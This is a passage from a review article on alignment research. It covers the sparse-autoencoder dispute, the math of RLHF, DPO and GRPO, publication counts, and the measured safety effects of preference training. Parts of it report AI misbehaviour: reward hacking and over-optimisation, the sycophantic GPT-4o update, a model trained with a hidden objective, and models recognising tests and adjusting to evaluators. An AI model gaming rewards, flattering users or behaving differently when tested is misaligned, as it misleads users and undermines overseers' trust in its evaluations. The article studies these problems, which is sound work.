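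"Plateau" is also the leftover category in Du and colleagues' scheme, for topics that are not classed as new, near a peak, in decline or in recovery. A topic in this category can have a recent share as low as 65% of its best month. One of the tests for a rising topic requires its share to grow by more than 0.1 percentage points a month. Mechanistic interpretability gained about 0.3 points at the five conferences in all of 2025, so the same growth in the feed would have failed that test. A recent record month could still have put the topic in the peak category, but a few papers can decide which month is the record for a small topic.

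A real slowdown is still possible because the two sources cover different periods. Most papers at the 2025 conferences date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, whereas the feed runs to April 2026. Attention among developers may have levelled off too recently for the conference counts to show it. The jump at TrustNLP in 2026 is evidence against a slowdown, but it comes from a single workshop. The plateau label is weak evidence of how much researchers publish, and for now the conference series is better evidence.

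### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

As the number of papers grew, so did doubts about sparse autoencoders, the wave's best-known tool. In early 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a test much like the one Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters and found that the resulting features often received automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a feature plays any part in what a model has learned.

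The other concern was whether sparse autoencoders were useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoders with simpler ones on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders, even when data were scarce or labels were wrong. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders the year before, reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity, did this almost perfectly. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

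In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a broader change of direction, having become less hopeful about reverse-engineering whole networks. They now favoured problems with a measurable result and the simplest method that worked. This partly gives critics of explainability what they had been asking for, since it requires researchers to define success before they choose a tool.

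Defenders replied that the tests had used sparse autoencoders for the wrong job. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe instead. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, as Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025. An experiment at Anthropic gives this some support. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders added.

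Others, including Leo Gao at OpenAI, argued that full understanding remained worth pursuing. In late 2025, Gao and his colleagues trained small language models in which most connections were zero, which let them isolate compact circuits for simple tasks. This approach avoids having to untangle a network after training, but the models are much less efficient than ordinary ones, and it is unclear whether the method can work at the size of commercial systems.

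Work in 2026 has not settled the dispute. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not apply their main criticism to research that aims only at a scientific understanding of networks, but they do apply it to sparse autoencoders when researchers present them as useful explanations. Among the TrustNLP papers that Gupta and colleagues describe, one uses sparse autoencoders to choose where to intervene in a multilingual model. Another finds that edits at a single layer can easily damage a model's recall of facts but rarely repair it. In a third, probes, the simpler alternative to sparse autoencoders, seemed to distinguish types of reasoning but were detecting the format of the task.

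## Preference alignment: rapid growth after 2022 and the turn to verifiable rewards

Preference alignment, like mechanistic interpretability, spread once researchers outside the large companies could download capable language models. From 2023 on, a university group could take a downloaded model and a public set of preference comparisons and run its own training experiments on rented hardware. Companies had developed RLHF with far larger budgets, and the number of papers rose quickly after a mathematical shortcut removed its most expensive steps. In 2025 much of the attention moved to verifiable rewards, which involve no preferences. The vocabulary changed at the same time, so preference research that remained can't be measured by keywords alone.

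### Three stages of training in InstructGPT

In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that led directly to ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in internet text, so it might respond to a question with more questions like it. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three stages to give useful answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats these stages as the standard form of RLHF.

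The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.

In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The training relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

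P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as likely as possible. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every answer's score would not change it.

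In the third stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the first-stage model assigns to it. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Raheja and Pochhi describe how, as the model moves further from its starting point, its score usually keeps rising while the real quality of its answers peaks and then falls.

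OpenAI's algorithm for this stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It uses another network to predict the score an answer will get. PPO makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and those that score below it less likely, but it limits how far a probability can usefully change in one step. The developer has to run four large networks (the model in training, its frozen earlier version, the reward model and the predictor) and generate new answers throughout. Raheja and Pochhi call the process notoriously unstable. Still, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

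### How DPO removes the reward model

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result. For any reward r, the model that maximises the objective above is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x).

Each answer's original probability goes up or down according to its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

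r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β × log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that depends only on the language model and its frozen earlier version. DPO trains the language model to make that prediction accurate. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

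L = −log σ(β × log[π(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)] − β × log[π(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities of two answers change during training as follows.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | −40 | −38 |
| Model in training | −35 | −43 |
| Change | +5 | −5 |

The expression inside σ is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Before training, both changes were zero, so σ was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs that the model still gets wrong will now affect training more than this one.

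The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.31 if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 15. The model would then be less likely to give the preferred answer, and the lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, which might be worse than either. Raheja and Pochhi list this effect, known as likelihood displacement, among the main failures of such methods.

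RLHF and DPO lead to the same model only under ideal conditions, according to the theoretical paper *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., ICML 2026). With unlimited data, the two methods agree if the reward model can represent people's true preferences and the language model can represent the ideal behaviour. If the reward model is too limited, DPO can do better because it learns from the preferences directly. This could matter in practice, since InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters but its reward model had only 6 billion. If the language model is too limited, RLHF can do better because it can still learn the right reward and then look for the best behaviour the language model can represent.

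RLHF can also need far less data than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a case with n comparisons in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is at least d/n, whereas a suitable reward model can reduce RLHF's error to about (k log d)/n. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, these values are 10,000/n and roughly 92/n. The case is artificial, but it helps explain why companies with large budgets had reason to keep using reward models after DPO appeared.

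### Cheap experiments and many named variants

DPO made preference training similar to ordinary classification. A researcher needs a dataset of answer pairs and enough memory for two copies of a model, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training. Many such datasets are available to download. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted preference method and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency.

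Collecting new human comparisons well still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, according to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The textbook also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data. University groups therefore had a strong reason to reuse public pairs, many of them labelled by other AI models, and to modify the loss function, which cost nothing to change.

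The resulting methods usually have similar names and differ from DPO in one or two ways.

| Method | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers |
| KTO | Learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs |
| SimPO | Drops the frozen model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length |
| ORPO | Drops the frozen model and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning |

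IPO, for example, replaces the DPO loss with the squared difference between the gap and 1/(2β). When β is 0.1, the target gap is 5. The gap in the example above is already 10, so IPO would shrink it toward 5, while DPO would keep widening it. IPO's target is meant to stop a model from becoming too certain about pairs on which people always agree.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 of its variants. Li's table dates all 19 to 2024, although IPO had appeared as a preprint in 2023. Li used each method to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model five times on grade-school math problems. With plain DPO, the model solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. With ORPO, the best variant, it solved 53.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 19 independent tests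 at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 percentage points lower.

The correction is strict, and five runs per method could easily miss a real improvement of two or three points. The choice of model also matters. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. Mathematics is an odd test for methods meant to capture people's tastes, but *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for writing product reviews in the style of particular users. IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO on that task, and several did noticeably worse.

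Li compares the result with a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators, in which most variants also failed to beat the original in a controlled test. The comparison suggests how the number of papers on a topic can grow faster than its methods improve. Li's experiments, about 240 training runs, took around 235 hours in total on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost about $700 at a rental price of $3 an hour. It could cost a group much less to test a new loss on one model and one dataset and write a paper about it.

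### Yearly counts of preference papers

No existing yearly count of preference-alignment papers covers the whole period from 2020 to 2026. The closest comes from *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. Xue, Zhang and colleagues grouped papers with similar titles and abstracts into more than 300 topics and had ChatGPT name them. They report that the topic named "preference alignment" passed 200 papers a year by 2025, as did reasoning and work on long texts.

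Their total for 2025 is 18,145 papers, so 200 papers would be about 1.1%. The collection is incomplete for that year. It has 7,269 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two smaller conferences, whereas Silva and Oduro count 12,319 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR alone. The difference is about the size of NeurIPS 2025, whose papers are probably missing. At the same 1.1%, the missing papers would add nearly 60 on preference alignment. The data for 2020 have a similar gap, with only 264 papers from the same group of conferences, so growth rates measured from that year would be misleading.

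Silva and Oduro found 398 papers about alignment training in 2020–2025, or 18.2% of their safety papers. They report yearly numbers for safety research as a whole, so the table roughly estimates the yearly number of alignment-training papers by assuming the share was 18.2% in every year.

| Year | Safety papers | Estimated alignment-training papers | Estimated share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
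| 2020 | 34 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 2021–2022 | 126 | 23 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 160 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 580 | 106 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 234 | 1.2% |

The real rise was probably steeper, because Silva and Oduro say that alignment training grew with the spread of chatbots. They group it with attacks, defences and tests of models, and this group rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. If alignment training made up the same third of the group every year, there would have been about 2 papers on it in 2020 and 254 in 2025. Either way, the 2025 estimate is between 1.1% and 1.3% of all papers, close to the figure from Xue and colleagues.

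The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the two studies count different things. Silva and Oduro include a paper only if safety is one of its main aims, so a method for imitating a customer's reviews would not qualify even if it used DPO. But their category seems to include unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model and often involves no preferences. The growth in the estimates comes from safety research in general, so they can't show whether preference research slowed in 2025. Silva and Oduro left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

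Other searches also show fast growth, but they cover different sets of papers. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, searched Google Scholar for the exact phrase "Reward Model" and describes the growth in papers as exponential. The phrase also appears in research on games and robots, and in papers that mention reward models only to explain why they avoid them. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF contributed to the growth of reinforcement learning after 2023, but their labels don't separate RLHF from research on reasoning.

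Conference counts also miss work that has spread elsewhere. *RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) reviews preference methods for video models, for different cultures and for faster responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, cites 2026 papers on human feedback in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*. Statisticians are working on the methods themselves, for example on how to choose which comparisons to ask people for, whereas when explainability moved into other disciplines, researchers there mostly applied existing methods.

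Preference alignment also developed its own benchmarks and reading lists, as the earlier waves had. Gehrmann examined up to 300 reward-model papers from each year and found that almost 40% of their citations went to similar work. Fewer than 10% went to the older research on measuring the quality of generated text, although both fields try to predict which output people will prefer. In one of Gehrmann's tests, a three-year-old program for rating English-to-Chinese translations chose the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the best large language model, which had far more parameters.

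### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Reward models can be wrong, and human comparisons are expensive. Verifiable rewards avoid both problems when a program can check the result. The program usually gives 1 point for success and 0 for failure. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI named this approach in late 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, an openly available model that worked through hard problems at length before answering. Many groups then began to copy the method.

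R1 relied on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had published a year earlier. GRPO does the same job as PPO without the network that predicts the expected score. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others. If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) ÷ s,

where μ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

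If the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

GRPO's formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. If a reward model trained on human comparisons gives four answers the scores 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.6, GRPO turns them into advantages of 1.26, 0.58, −0.48 and −1.36 and continues as before. Sharma and colleagues present GRPO as one of three ways to carry out the last stage of RLHF. DeepSeek used a trained reward model in the paper that introduced GRPO.

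Conversely, Li trained models with DPO on pairs of model-generated answers to mathematics problems, with no human comparisons. An algorithm's name is therefore weak evidence of the kind of feedback used.

| Algorithm | Used with preferences | Used with a check |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A person picks the better of two answers | A correct answer is paired with a wrong one |
| PPO | A reward model scores the answer | A program tests the answer |
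| GRPO | A reward model scores the group | A program tests the group |

Verifiable rewards became popular partly because they worked well on problems with clear answers. In Li's tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0% of the grade-school problems when trained with a version of GRPO, compared with 49.1% when trained with DPO. But on a harder set of mathematics problems, the best and worst of five methods differed by only about half a percentage point. Li suggests that GRPO's lead on the easier set came largely from learning to present answers in the required form. Verifiable rewards are also hard to apply to many other tasks. A program can't easily check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, for example, so preferences remain the obvious source of feedback for much of what people ask chatbots to do.

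### What the fall in "RLHF" measures

The clearest sign of the change comes from Paper Espresso, a feed of preprints popular with Hugging Face users, in which Du and colleagues traced keywords within each topic. In mid-2024, the keyword "RLHF" appeared on about 25% of the papers about reinforcement learning. By early 2025, "GRPO" appeared on about 65%, and "verifiable rewards" was also becoming more common. They describe this as a turn from preference-based training to training on verifiable results.

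The percentages are based on few papers. The feed averaged only 36 papers on reinforcement learning a month, and the topic grew most in 2025, so a quarter of a month's papers in mid-2024 was probably fewer than ten. Because the feed reflects what is popular with developers, it may also overrepresent a method that had just produced a famous model.

The number of RLHF papers may not have fallen. For example, if 25% of 20 papers mentioned RLHF in one month and 8% of 60 did a year later, there would be about five each time. Reinforcement learning grew quickly enough to make something like this possible.

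Some of the change also comes from vocabulary. The language model that labels the feed gives each paper only four to six keywords, so it might have tagged a study that trains a reward model on human comparisons and then uses GRPO as "RLHF" in 2024 and "GRPO" in 2025.

New vocabulary can't explain the whole decline. Du and colleagues found that RLHF and DPO also appeared in a shrinking share of papers on large language models, while the shares for GRPO, verifiable rewards and step-by-step reasoning grew. DPO is a preference method in most of its uses, so its decline suggests that developers were paying relatively less attention to preferences. Papers on large language models were themselves a shrinking share of the feed, although their number grew.

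Other evidence points to a surge in reasoning research. Khanbayov and Kurban found 47 conference papers with the keyword "reasoning" in 2024 and 216 in 2025, an increase from 0.3% to 1.1% of papers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists 8 papers from 2024 and 109 from 2025, and "reasoning" is among the most common words in their titles. The survey includes only papers about learning from limited data. Its search may also have been most thorough for recent work, but that alone can't explain a nearly fourteenfold increase.

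Xue and colleagues found more than 200 papers a year on each of reasoning and preference alignment by 2025, so reasoning did not replace preference alignment at that year's conferences. However, researchers had written most of those papers before the middle of 2025, and many before R1 came out. Conference data from 2026 would be a better test of whether researchers then moved away from preferences.

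Research on preference alignment continued in 2026. Shi and colleagues presented their comparison of RLHF and DPO at ICML that year, Li's study dates from March, and *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* appeared in October. In May, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still described PPO as the standard algorithm for RLHF and reported considerable research into alternatives. These few examples can't show whether the number of papers per year is rising or falling. The evidence supports a decline in the field's share of attention within reinforcement learning from mid-2024, but there is no good evidence yet that fewer papers are being published.

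### Preference training in commercial models

Companies more often added verifiable rewards to preference training than replaced it with them. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training with DPO on newly collected human comparisons. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and then a method it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

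DeepSeek trained R1 partly on preferences, although people often cite it as a model trained without them. That description fits R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned from checks on its answers and their format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them if training went on longer. Preferences played a smaller part in training R1 than in training InstructGPT.

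Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 also lists human feedback among the company's training techniques, along with Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model compares answers according to written principles. The method counts as preference alignment because these comparisons are still judgements of which answer is better, even though people make fewer of them.

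Rubrics are harder to classify. Gehrmann describes them as a popular way to give detailed feedback, in which a model scores an answer on a list of specific criteria, such as whether medical advice mentions a dangerous side effect. A criterion like this resembles a pass-or-fail test, but someone has to choose the criteria, and a model has to judge whether the answer meets them. A study could therefore count a training run that uses rubrics as either preference alignment or its replacement.

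Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Companies seldom publish how much of their training uses each kind of reward, and outsiders can't work it out because the companies also keep their human comparison data private.

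## What preference-alignment research has contributed to safety

Companies keep most of their training data private, so judging preference training as a safety method depends largely on published experiments. These show that preference training makes models refuse more harmful requests and write less toxic text. They also show that training a model too hard on a learned reward makes it worse at what the raters wanted. Many papers on new training methods don't measure either effect.

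### The original purpose

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave two reasons for learning from people's choices. The first was that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a clear score, and it is hard to write one for a task like scrambling an egg. The second was the danger of badly specified goals, which they linked to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They therefore meant the method from the start to make AI both more useful and safer.

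Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The researchers then taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They had no formula for a good backflip but could recognise one, so the result directly demonstrated the safety idea on a small scale.

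Their experiments also produced an early failure. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up endless rallies. Adding comparisons throughout training helped prevent this. DPO in its usual form also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the condition that caused this failure.

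### How much later work is about safety

No published count sorts all preference-alignment papers by purpose. The closest is in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), which searched 37,260 abstracts from 2022–2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers. Annotators found 497 papers about alignment and kept the 281 that dealt with both text and socially desirable behaviour. Software then grouped these by the words in their abstracts.

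| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences and optimising for them | 75 | 27% |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 | 23% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 45 | 16% |
| Jailbreaks, red-teaming and safety constraints | 32 | 11% |
| Personalisation | 25 | 9% |
| Work across languages | 21 | 7% |
| Factuality and consistency | 17 | 6% |

The groups on safety constraints and factuality make up 17% of the papers, and no group is about human oversight. But 17% probably understates interest in safety, because some of the 75 papers on preferences try to balance helpfulness against harmlessness and honesty. When annotators labelled each paper's goal by hand, safety was the most common goal they could identify, though even more often they could not tell from the abstract what the model was supposed to be aligned to.

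Silva and Oduro's data cannot supply the missing share either, because the 398 papers they found on alignment training all have safety as a main aim. Only 17% of these papers' abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. Silva and Oduro found another 113 papers on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. Of all the safety papers they found, 94% use automated metrics and about 1% study people.

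The tests researchers choose for new DPO variants are another clue to how much this work contributes to safety, though a few examples are not a representative sample. *ξ-DPO* (2026) compares a new variant with eight earlier methods, using tests that follow those for SimPO and measure general quality rather than refusals or harm. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the trained model's answers are better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations. A third test requires the model to write database queries.

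Raheja and Pochhi compare PPO, DPO and five variants on the same two benchmarks, a third test of answer quality, and a test of grade-school mathematics. Their table's caption mentions safety results, but the table has no column for them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several tests for harmlessness and resistance to attack, but a researcher can still present a new loss function as an advance in alignment without using any of them.

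### Measured benefits

InstructGPT provided the first widely known evidence of a safety benefit. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results on toxicity were more mixed. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were more toxic than GPT-3's. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It also did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

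Researchers responded by collecting separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset has a part for each. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses only the harmlessness part to study how raters weigh principles, because the helpfulness comparisons are more about style and correctness. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, each pair of answers has separate rankings for helpfulness and safety.

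A method called Safe-RLHF, one of several that *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses for comparison, trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. It then looks for the language model that

maximises the average of r(x, y), provided that the average of c(x, y) stays below a set limit.

Training maximises r − λc, where r is the helpfulness score and c is the harm score, and raises λ while the average harm score is above the limit. A gain in helpfulness therefore can't make up for exceeding the limit, which it could do if a single score covered both. But the limit applies to the average, so individual answers can still be harmful.

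Later experiments found clear gains from safety training. In *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), a model's score on a safety test called IHD rose from 0.65 to 0.82 with PPO and 0.83 with DPO. Two new methods from the study reached 0.94 and 0.95. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) reports that toxicity fell to a negligible 0.006 as models fitted the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons more closely.

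In both cases, the inventors of the method tested it themselves. Low toxicity on ordinary prompts also reveals little about what a determined attacker could do. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the published defences they tested. *SafeEvo* (2026) uses a more demanding design. It trains models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, then measures how often they comply with harmful requests from two other datasets. It also tests the models' mathematics, general knowledge and tendency to refuse harmless questions.

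To compare alignment methods fairly, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) applies PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO to the same starting model with the same mix of general and safety data, and measures safety alongside factuality and diversity.

All of these methods assume that people's choices contain information about safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) tested this with more than 5,100 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two medical answers and rated the safety of each.

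| | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice directly contradicted the clinician's own rating | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Preferred answer rated no higher than the other | 46.0% | 39.0% |

In 19.8% of the comparisons, the preferred answer scored no better on any safety measure. The clinicians seldom chose the more dangerous answer, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn about harmlessness from only about half of those choices. This supports collecting separate safety ratings, even when the raters are experts.

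### When a higher reward makes answers worse

A reward model only estimates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training relies too heavily on that estimate. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised language models against those reward models, and tracked the gold score.

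They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to answers. With d = √K, the gain in the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. For this method, K is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be calculated by hand. The first curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β), where α sets the initial benefit and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

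| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is worse than choosing from 10, because a larger pool contains more answers that the small reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on experiments with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well.

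Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely did better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

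More recent theory explains how much the comparisons themselves can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further training can't be expected to help and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 21%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted pattern.

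Developers can therefore estimate when to stop, which DeepSeek did only roughly for R1. They can also combine several reward models, or penalize answers whose reward is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both remedies reduce the damage, but neither makes the reward exact. The gold standard in all these experiments is also a model, so the experiments can't detect errors it shares with the people it replaces.

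### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could cause harm, because people sometimes prefer to hear what they already believe. A model that learns to exploit this is called sycophantic. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that agreeing with a user's stated views made an answer more likely to win a comparison. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

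Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas and encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Results from its usual tests and trials with users had been good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

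OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat problems of this kind as reasons to delay a release. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o, so the company could reduce the problem once it measured it. However, Christiano warned in November 2026 that models can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that does this could score well on a sycophancy test and still flatter its users.

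### The problems listed in 2023

The best-known critique of RLHF is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). It groups the problems by whether they arise in the human judgements, the reward model or the final training of the language model. It also separates problems that better versions of RLHF could solve from those that need a different approach. Progress on these problems has been uneven since then.

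| Problem | Progress since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Raters make careless or biased judgements | Partial: rubrics and AI raters make judgements more consistent but add errors of their own |
| People can't judge work that is too hard for them | Little: research on scalable oversight has grown but has no accepted solution |
| One reward can't represent people who disagree | Partial: developers can separate helpfulness from harm or adapt a model to each user |
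| Reinforcement learning is difficult and unstable | Largely avoidable with DPO, which has weaknesses of its own |
| Models exploit errors in the reward | Partial: developers can predict and limit it |

The second problem matters most for safety and gets worse as models improve. A rater who can't find the flaw in a long proof or program will reward a convincing mistake. Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safeguards and having companies disclose more about how they use it.

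### Biases that preference training left in place

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether training for harmlessness also removes racial bias that a model does not state openly. They gave Llama 3 8B pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. For each personality trait t, they calculated

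q(t) = the average of log[P(t | African American English) ÷ P(t | Standard American English)].

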